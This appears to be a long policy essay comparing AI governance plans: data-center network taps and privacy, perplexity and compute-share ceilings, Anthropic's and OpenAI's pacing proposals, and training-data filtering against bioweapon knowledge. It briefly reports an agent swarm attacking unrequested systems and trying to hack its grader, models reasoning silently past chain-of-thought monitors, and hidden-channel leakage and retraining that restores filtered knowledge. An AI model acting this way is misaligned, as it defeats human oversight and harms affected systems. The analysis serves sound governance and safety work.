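The ban matters more because, under the plan, governments would tap the cables that carry data to and from the chips inside the data centers. The critic argues that this would make nearly all inference physically available to governments in readable form, and that by the 2030s nearly everything would pass through inference. People would ask an AI how to run a business, design an engine or win an election. The critic compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer.

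The plan does offer consumers zero data retention, but the critic says that it caps the amount of computing that can run this way. Kokotajlo answered the post without disputing the figures:

| Type of inference | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total if every cap is full |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, for consumers | 100 thousand | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
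| No zero retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" apparently means that operators keep a random share of the requests and delete the rest.

The table assumes far more computing power than exists today. While chips are scarcer, the quotas are more generous than they look. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, the two private quotas would cover all of them. The tighter restriction would then be on model quality, because the critic says only comparatively weak models may run without retention.

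Even 100,000 chips can hold a lot of conversation. Suppose each chip does 10^14 useful operations per second, a tenth of its peak, and the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. A token then takes about 8 × 10^10 operations, so the chips together produce

100,000 × 10^14 / (8 × 10^10) = 1.25 × 10^8 tokens per second,

or about 11 trillion a day. If 1.2 billion people shared them, each would get some 9,000 tokens a day, around 7,000 words. That is enough to ask about a rash or a divorce. An AI agent working on someone's accounts could use it up in minutes. The plan could therefore protect much of today's casual chat and still leave most AI work open to inspection.

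### What the plan's defenders say

Alexander thinks talk of a surveillance state is wildly exaggerated. He compares the rules for chips to American rules for controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax. The factories that make Xanax and the pharmacies that buy it register with the government and submit to inspections. Doctors and patients find the paperwork maddening, but a month's supply still costs $14 and nobody thinks the rules have ended freedom. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance to the 95th.

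This is persuasive as an account of the chip rules, since inspecting a few factories and some very large buildings is ordinary regulation. But the comparison has little bearing on the taps, which are the critic's concern. It is also awkward because, as Alexander himself mentions, pharmacies record every sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Those rules do reach the individual customer, and the record concerns something private.

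He also argues that Washington has already moved far in this direction. In January 2026, according to Alexander, the Trump administration quietly adopted rules that require chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers and prove that those customers check their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify that the chips are physically secure and send them to an outside laboratory to confirm that they are no more powerful than reported. Customers must promise not to disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without informing the government. Alexander had not heard any of Plan A's critics complain about these rules.

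The precedent is narrower than he makes it sound. By his own account, the rules set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Plan A would cover every large owner of AI chips, including Americans at home. Nothing he lists lets an inspector see what a chip is computing. Still, the rules show that governments can track chips from buyer to buyer without reading anyone's conversations.

Finally, Alexander points out that companies already monitor chatbots, as the Canadian shooting showed. He adds that Plan A, with its zero retention for consumers, may be the only way to end this monitoring. That would be true only for conversations within the quota.

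*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes a related argument. Krier, who once worked for the UK government, had objected that the verification system could detect a country breaking the deal but was not built to prevent abuse. The response says the American government can already see into data centers if it wants to. It argues that the taps spread power, because they would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now.

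This is a good argument about the code that trains a model, which the public has reason to inspect. For private conversations it supports the opposite conclusion, since a user gains nothing when a second government can read them. A commenter on the LessWrong critique also notes that the US government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing, but would no longer have to give anyone a reason if it had its own access to the hardware.

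### How a tap could check without reading everything

A tap does not have to pass on what it sees. Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a way to avoid this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that asks experts to find its mistakes. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from data. If a single comma changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody can turn the hash back into the text. Suppose American inspectors want to check a Chinese data center:

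1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the passing data and sends the Americans only those. It runs no software that a hacker could alter.
2. The Chinese operator keeps the data itself. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the Americans pick some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a small, isolated set of computers inside its own building. If the data is missing or doesn't match the hash, the operator has failed the check.
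4. China, the United States and a third party each supply some of those computers. Each set reruns the work that the operator says it did and tests whether the work followed the rules.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short result in a format that both countries approved beforehand. When nothing is wrong, it can be as little as a list of the hashes they checked.

If the chips spent Tuesday answering customers with an approved model, as the operator claims, rerunning the model should give exactly the same answers. The answers will not match if the chips were secretly training something else.

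The sample can be small. If a fraction p of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check n randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that cheats in one piece of work out of a thousand. That holds whether the data center handles a million requests or a billion. At a billion requests, the checks expose only about one in 330,000.

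Random checks therefore work well for enforcing a ceiling, because secret training takes an enormous amount of computing. They are nearly useless for finding a lone user who wants to make a pathogen. If one request in a billion is dangerous, 3,000 checks have a three-in-a-million chance of including it, and reaching a 95 percent chance would require checking 950 million. A government could enforce the limit on training while leaving almost every conversation private, but the same light sampling would not stop rare misuse of the powerful models that the rising ceiling eventually allows.

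### What exists so far

Engineers can already buy many of the parts. Exchanges use network taps to record trading, and the Frankfurt stock exchange has 60 of them. Standard programmable chips can compute hashes as fast as the data arrives. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that tapping traffic in and out of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the building and its equipment. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

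Nobody has yet put the parts together into a system that two hostile governments could trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap whose processors check one another, but engineers still have to build it and try to break it. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable switch to build a device that scrubs hidden signals out of network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a device with its logic fixed in hardware. No such device exists, and neither do cheap, mass-produced filters to stop data from leaking through power lines. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years.

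Leaks are a particular problem for privacy. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. But at that rate 10.8 megabytes, or nearly two million words, could leak each day. A standard that prevents theft of the model could therefore still leak thousands of conversations. This is one reason Cankaya wants much stricter protection for the isolated computers, which handle customers' data and include machines that a foreign government supplied.

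Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for those machines. They let an operator prove mathematically that it followed a rule without showing anyone the data. Generating the proofs is still slow. One system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Inspectors only need proofs for a random sample, so the method may become practical.

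### What a later government could read

All of this protects the operator's country from the inspecting country, but it does much less to protect users from their own government. Cankaya assumes that the operator and its government may work together, and leaves the readable data with the operator. If that government orders the operator to hand over the conversations, neither the tap nor zero-knowledge proofs would prevent it.

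The design could even leave more user data for a government to take. An operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data behind a hash, so it has to keep the data, or the means to reproduce it, for as long as an inspector might ask. Cankaya sees this as a strength, since inspectors could search old records with better software and find tricks they had missed, which would be impossible under true zero retention. As a compromise, the countries could choose the sample within, say, an hour and let the operator erase everything else. Most conversations would then be deleted, but inspectors could not go back and search them.

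The isolated computers are also deliberately programmable, so that inspectors can check new rules without new hardware. The first program might check only whether a data center is training a model, but a later one could search for users who criticize the government. Neither country could make this change alone, because the computers' outputs must match before they release anything. That requirement wouldn't protect people whom both governments want to watch, and the governments could also agree to check a larger sample.

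Stronger protection would have to limit what the operator holds. Customers might keep the keys to their encrypted records, as in the system OpenAI previewed in August 2026, or a law might require early deletion. Even if a later legislature repealed the law, it could not recover conversations the operator had already erased.

### Keeping the ceiling and dropping the privacy terms

The critic calls zero retention "completely detachable" from the rest of the plan. The United States has a strong incentive to find any chips China hides, and it can threaten to destroy both countries' computing power, but it loses nothing if China starts storing its citizens' conversations. The plan contains elaborate measures to keep both countries in the chip agreement, and according to the critic nothing comparable protects privacy.

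Another commenter argues more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan that leaves power with the governments carrying it out, and that those governments will prefer the second plan. Alexander similarly concedes, when discussing open models, that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and skip the requirement to publish research.

Kokotajlo accepts that the US and China might start with Plan A and slide into something more authoritarian, but replies that this could happen under the other plans too. He also thinks that a group of governments that includes real democracies is much less frightening than a single dictator, and that the plan's transparency rules would make abuse harder to hide.

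The objection is still strong, partly for a technical reason that neither side raises. An inspector can prove that an operator has certain data by asking for it, but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. So even governments that sincerely wanted to enforce each other's privacy promises would find this harder than counting chips. Users would also have fewer private alternatives than they have today. Someone who distrusts AI companies can now download an open-weight model, but after 2030 the models they could run privately would be aging.

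Competition might supply some of the missing pressure to protect privacy, since companies barred from offering a more capable model than their rivals would have reason to offer a more private one. One commenter suggests that if European governments shared an AI system for their state secrets, they would insist on auditing it so that none could spy on the others, and ordinary customers might then use it too. The critic doubts that governments would extend such protection to foreigners. Alexander expects that the US could tell foreign companies to block American customers, and that only people who know how to disguise their location would get around the block.

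Kokotajlo's offer of a much larger private quota would help more, provided it came with a short deadline for deletion. But the plan denies zero retention to strong models because people could use them to do dangerous research, so each extension of the quota to a stronger model gives up some protection against such research.

### Whether a full halt would need less surveillance

The alternatives to Plan A include Plan S, which shuts down AI development altogether. Kokotajlo concedes that on surveillance, only Plan S "can seriously claim to be less scary". Whether Plan S would in fact be less scary depends on what happens to the models people already have.

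If governments dismantled most AI data centers, users would be safe from this kind of monitoring because they would hardly use AI. If existing models stayed in service, as under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would still have to confirm that data centers were not secretly training new ones, though random checks might be enough. They would need to look at what users were doing only if the existing models were good enough to help with dangerous work. An early halt would avoid that problem, but a rising ceiling is certain to run into it if the plan succeeds.

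A halt also has to last longer, which creates other targets for surveillance. One supporter of a halt, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and ideally make it illegal to train as an AI researcher. Another commenter, who helped produce Plan A, prefers either a halt or heavy limits on the supply of chips, and estimates that the limits could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Fewer chips would mean fewer data centers to inspect. But any hidden cluster would be more valuable because everyone else would have less computing power, so governments would have more reason to hunt for small ones.

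According to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the debate, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Plan A doesn't recommend Plan S, on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Kokotajlo's concession is therefore right about the people who use AI, at least if the halt comes before models can do dangerous work. For decades, the people who build it would face closer scrutiny than under Plan A. There are tens of thousands of them, compared with more than a billion chatbot users.

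## Ceilings set by measured capability instead of compute

A compute limit does not restrict strong models trained with less compute than the limit, and by late 2026 there were many of those. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many took far less, and some of them advanced the frontier. A ceiling at the threshold in California's law would have allowed all of those models. The training figures and the claim about the frontier come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng on a post by Anthropic's chief science officer.

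A rule could instead limit a model's measured capability. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to do this in November 2026, and Anthropic published its objections and its own plan within two weeks. Both companies speak of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI systems. Any ceiling under pacing is temporary and rises as safety work advances.

### What log-perplexity measures

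A language model first learns to predict the next token, in a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, mostly reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies compare their models by log-perplexity, also called the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, measured after pretraining.

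To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the right ones probabilities of 90, 80, 50 and 5 percent. The four errors are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00, so the average is about 1.0. About three quarters of the total comes from the token with a 5 percent probability. A model that gave every right token a probability of 100 percent would score zero.

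Plain perplexity is e^L. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a fair coin toss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values from Pachocki's post. The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. Pachocki treats the measure as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which AI developers nearly always compute with natural logarithms, so the natural base is the likelier one. The last column shows the result if OpenAI used base 2.

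| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (natural base) | Perplexity (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 1.60 to 1.62 |

The differences look small because the average covers every token, including the many that any decent model gets right. An improvement in the second decimal place can reflect much better prediction of the few hard tokens.

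OpenAI published log-perplexity values for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

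The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports both points and doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

### A limit tied to how well developers can supervise their models

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring the behavior of AI systems (not of their users). His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

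He ties the two together because a monitor learns less from reading a model's reasoning when the model can work out more silently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down. The study relied on imperfect proxies, as its summary says, but it predicts that models will become harder to supervise in this way as they grow more intelligent.

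An advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it still covers a model even if better methods reduce the compute needed to train it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity much better than compute alone for about this reason, since more efficient methods account for much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also follow the loss during a training run and stop when it gets close to the limit. But perplexity cannot be used to find people who never agreed to the limit, and more efficient methods would still let smaller groups reach the forbidden level on smaller clusters.

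Choosing the limit is also hard. Developers learned that major mathematics begins around 0.76 only because OpenAI built the model. Pachocki writes that he does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that companies may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A government that wanted to set the limit just below the level at which a model can design a pathogen would not know what number to choose.

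### What the measure misses

The largest gap is in OpenAI's own figures, where GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 despite coming out almost three years later. In between, OpenAI's models had learned to work through long problems step by step, and nearly all of that progress came from later training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. A limit slightly above GPT-4's level, adopted by the industry in 2023, would have allowed nearly all of those improvements.

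Anthropic's reply makes the same point by comparing particular models. Its author, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, also led the 2020 study of how prediction error falls with compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reliably track capability, and 凤凰网科技 reports the scores behind this claim. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

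Kaplan also worries that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that one of today's pretrained models could become a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a system could probably build still smarter ones without anyone crossing the perplexity limit.

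The prediction score also leaves out tools. A model that can run programs, search the internet and spend money can do far more than one that only writes text, but both get the same score. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, prefers to test in an isolated environment which tasks an agent can complete and whether it respects the limits on its access. These tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they can't start until there is a working model.

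The choice of test text matters too. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's figures as showing how well models predict unseen code. A score on code is only indirect evidence of what a model knows about virology. Two models could get the same score on code and differ greatly in how much they know about viruses, which is what matters for a narrow ban on pathogen research.

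### Comparing companies, and cheating

Published error scores cannot be compared directly between companies, because they are averages per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 76. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while the one that splits it into 150 scores 0.51 and appears to be far over the limit, since a lower error is taken to mean a more capable model.

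The fix is to divide the error by the number of characters in the passage, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments are easy. Davidmanheim accepted this but objected that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them. The companies also use different test texts. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that when Anthropic published its own curve next to OpenAI's, only the shapes were comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily put together a single test for all the companies.

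Cheating is a harder problem, because a legal limit would tempt developers to make their models look less capable than they are, the reverse of the temptation on most AI tests. Kaplan thinks a company could do this with almost no loss in what its model can really do. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company might have hidden. They expect disputes even among honest people, because a company may have good reasons to change its training method in a way that happens to lower the score.

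They support a perplexity limit anyway because they think it would delay dangerous capabilities somewhat, that auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, and that the industry could improve the standard over time. Kaplan's answer is to track loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Adding measures makes it harder to cheat on all of them but gives companies more to dispute.

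### Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a more ambitious but less detailed proposal than Pachocki's. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They ask AI companies to agree on such limits and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

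*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that those behind it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. The statement adds that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

The statement mentions perplexity as a possible measure but gives no number, and it names nobody who would enforce a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the statement's title, Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company that publicly accepts the principle will find it harder to oppose a law based on it. But OpenAI could approve almost any model under the present wording.

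Like the rising ceiling in Plan A, a limit set relative to human ability would do little to support a ban on dangerous knowledge, because a model limited to the level of the best human experts could still do dangerous work for anyone who asked.

### What Anthropic has done and what it asks of the law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put less weight on a single number. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within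 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He does not want to stop AI development. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

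The September plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give an outside team, from an organization such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the resulting models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The rest of the plan requires governments. It calls for common limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever agreement with authoritarian states can be verified.

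*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a model with significantly greater abilities could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Pacing would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

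Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily, in a weaker form:

| Measure | What Anthropic has done | What Amodei asks of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Begun working with them | Require them at every frontier company |
| Waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Holding back a model | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Let the government block training, internal use or release |

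The delayed run will start in January instead of November. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei's main reasons were to make the model's parameters more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no particular security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had paused training in September, so both companies have held back training at least once without a law setting a ceiling.

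These steps differ in how much time they gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long each would delay an AI system that can fully automate AI research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days gains about two months, and the 14-day version about two weeks. Both figures assume that the rule stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week delay of one training run gains only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

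The delay gains so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. When the run starts, it can use methods they have improved for another six weeks. Any ceiling that restricts training but not research has this weakness. Unused improvements build up, and someone who steals them or abandons the limit can catch up quickly.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland believes this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would also rather limit the computing used for research than have regulators judge whether each model is safe enough, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

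The waiting period has the same measurement problem. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody must decide which improvements are significant. A company could release many small improvements and argue that none of them is.

### Limiting how much compute goes into research

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained in mid-November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. The same week, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offered one of the more concrete answers. It would let companies build models of any ability but limit the share of their compute that goes into making AI more capable.

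Each company would log everything its chips do and sort the work into categories. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In an illustrative example, a company that is not pacing itself uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research, including the 2 percent that serves customers but also feeds into training. Other work for customers takes 19 percent. After the company shifts chips to other work, research takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

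The actual proposal is a cap of 15 percent. In a post announcing the plan under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. The estimate depends on when the explosion would otherwise have come and how much research slows with less computing, both of which are very uncertain. Larsen and Dean call the delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put something more lasting in place, such as Plan A or a full halt.

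A cap on the share also gets weaker as companies buy more chips. A cut from 66 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing then tripled every year, research would be back to its original amount after

log(4.4) / log(3) ≈ 1.35 years,

or about 16 months. It would still have less than it would without the cap, but more than it had on the day the cap began.

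Research will be hard to distinguish from other work. Dean and Larsen count a project as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. A company has good reason to describe a borderline project as safety work or customer service. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that additional checks could keep the error to around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reports using 15 percent of its computing for capability research might actually be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the cap allows.

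The AI Futures Project has also considered an age limit, under which only models at least nine months old could do AI research. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. A company that finished a stronger model every three months would have to do its research with a model about three generations old. Customers could still use the newer models, and the company's safety researchers could study them. But the company would own strong models that it couldn't use for research, so if it broke the rule or the rule lapsed, its research could speed up suddenly. Companies could verify an age limit with much the same logs as a compute cap, since the logs record which model did each piece of work.

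### Who gets inspected, and how closely

All of these proposals put the inspectors inside AI companies, but they differ in what the inspectors would need to see.

| Proposal | Who gets inspected | How deeply | Where it touches user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Teams that pretrain models | Auditors test the model and read the training code and data | Conversations that the company trains on |
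| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI companies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff throughout a company | Ongoing access much like an employee's | Any user records the evaluators may open |
| Waiting period or age limit | Staff who use AI for research | Records of which model did which work | Customers who might use a new model for AI research |
| Cap on research computing | Everyone who runs work on the company's chips | Logs of users, models, code and data sets | Customer account keys, and conversations that the company has stored |

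Employee-level access for evaluators intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring users does. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the MIRI treaty's estimate, while more than a billion people use chatbots. Staff also know that the evaluators are there, and the evaluators are interested in their work, not their health or marriages. But each employee comes under closer scrutiny than a user does from a filter that checks for a few kinds of misuse.

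Evaluators with "employee-like" access need not see customers' conversations, because most employees should not see them either. Anthropic, for example, closes stored conversations with its strongest models to staff by default. But to check whether a company's misuse filters work, an evaluator has to look at some of what they flagged and some of what they let through. Investigating an incident might also lead an evaluator to a customer's account. A law that requires embedded evaluators could limit access to those cases and have the company log each time an evaluator opens a conversation.

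The compute cap affects customers more directly. For each piece of customer work, the log that Dean and Larsen propose includes the account key, the model, the number of tokens and the conversation itself, unless the customer has zero data retention. An auditor needs some of this to check that the company isn't running its own research through what looks like a customer's account. The company already has most of this information, so the audit mainly adds another organization that can see it. As with the network taps in Plan A, a small random sample would be enough to catch large-scale cheating, so the auditor wouldn't need to copy the whole log.

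Waiting periods create a different problem once a company releases the new model. If the law bars everyone from using the model to improve future frontier models, a rival company's engineers could break it with an ordinary paid account, so the provider would have to examine what its customers are working on. If the law binds only the company that built the model, that company's customers keep their privacy, but its rivals can use the model for research before it can.

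Even where the inspectors never see a conversation, companies still monitor their own users. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of compute for programs that look for misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent, roughly in step with the growth in service to customers. The company would therefore check more requests, each about as closely as before. Pacing is meant to let stronger models arrive later and with better safeguards, some of which work by monitoring users.

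## Removing dangerous material from training data

The ceilings described so far limit a model's general capability, so they make it less useful for medicine as well as for weapons. A developer could instead try to limit one dangerous ability by removing the material that teaches it from the training data. The model could still improve at other work, and nobody would need to read users' conversations.

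Whether filtering works depends on how much dangerous abilities overlap with useful ones. If both rest on the same skill, filtering should either weaken the useful abilities too or leave the dangerous one intact. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, expects the dangerous one to survive, arguing that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives because the same competence covers both. Researchers can test this claim by training two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without, and comparing them.

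### How a filter works

A filtering experiment has five steps.

1. Researchers decide what to remove.
2. Software sorts the training documents into those that contain it and those that don't.
3. The researchers drop the flagged documents and train a model on the rest.
4. They test the model on the targeted subject and on others.
5. They try to bring the missing ability back, as someone who downloaded the model might.

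The sorting is difficult because a training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents and the meaning of words depends on context. "Virus", for example, can be a biological or a computing term. A strict filter discards a lot of harmless text, while a loose one leaves fragments of dangerous material that models can learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences.

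A filter also gathers the documents its makers consider most dangerous into one collection, which someone has to guard or destroy.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed public test of filtering a language model's training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They targeted facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, so they could publish the results.

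Their filter starts with a list of technical terms that another AI model extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small classifier determines whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.

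Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, while random guessing among the four answers should score 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The unfiltered model had scored above 50 percent on the standard test.

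The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They tested 53 academic subjects, from law to physics, as well as reading comprehension and common sense about everyday objects. A developer could remove this kind of dangerous knowledge from a model of this size without noticeable damage to its other abilities.

### Putting the knowledge back

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training by adjusting the model's parameters to scramble how it processes the unwanted subject. Researchers call this unlearning. It is cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back after a few hundred steps of retraining. One of the strongest such methods, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that retrained such a model on its own documents could undo the protection by accident.

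The filtered models did not regain the knowledge from Wikipedia. They also resisted deliberate retraining on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the other methods did.

That is still a small amount of training. By the formula used for compute thresholds, it takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

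or about seven hours on one H100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of such a run at about $50. Even the inspectors of the MIRI treaty, who would look for clusters of more than 16 chips, would have no reason to notice it.

The dangerous text may be harder to get than the chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. If so, how long a filter stays effective depends on how well a society guards the dangerous documents. Guarding them is again a narrow ban, so the filter supports the ban but can't replace it.

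Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

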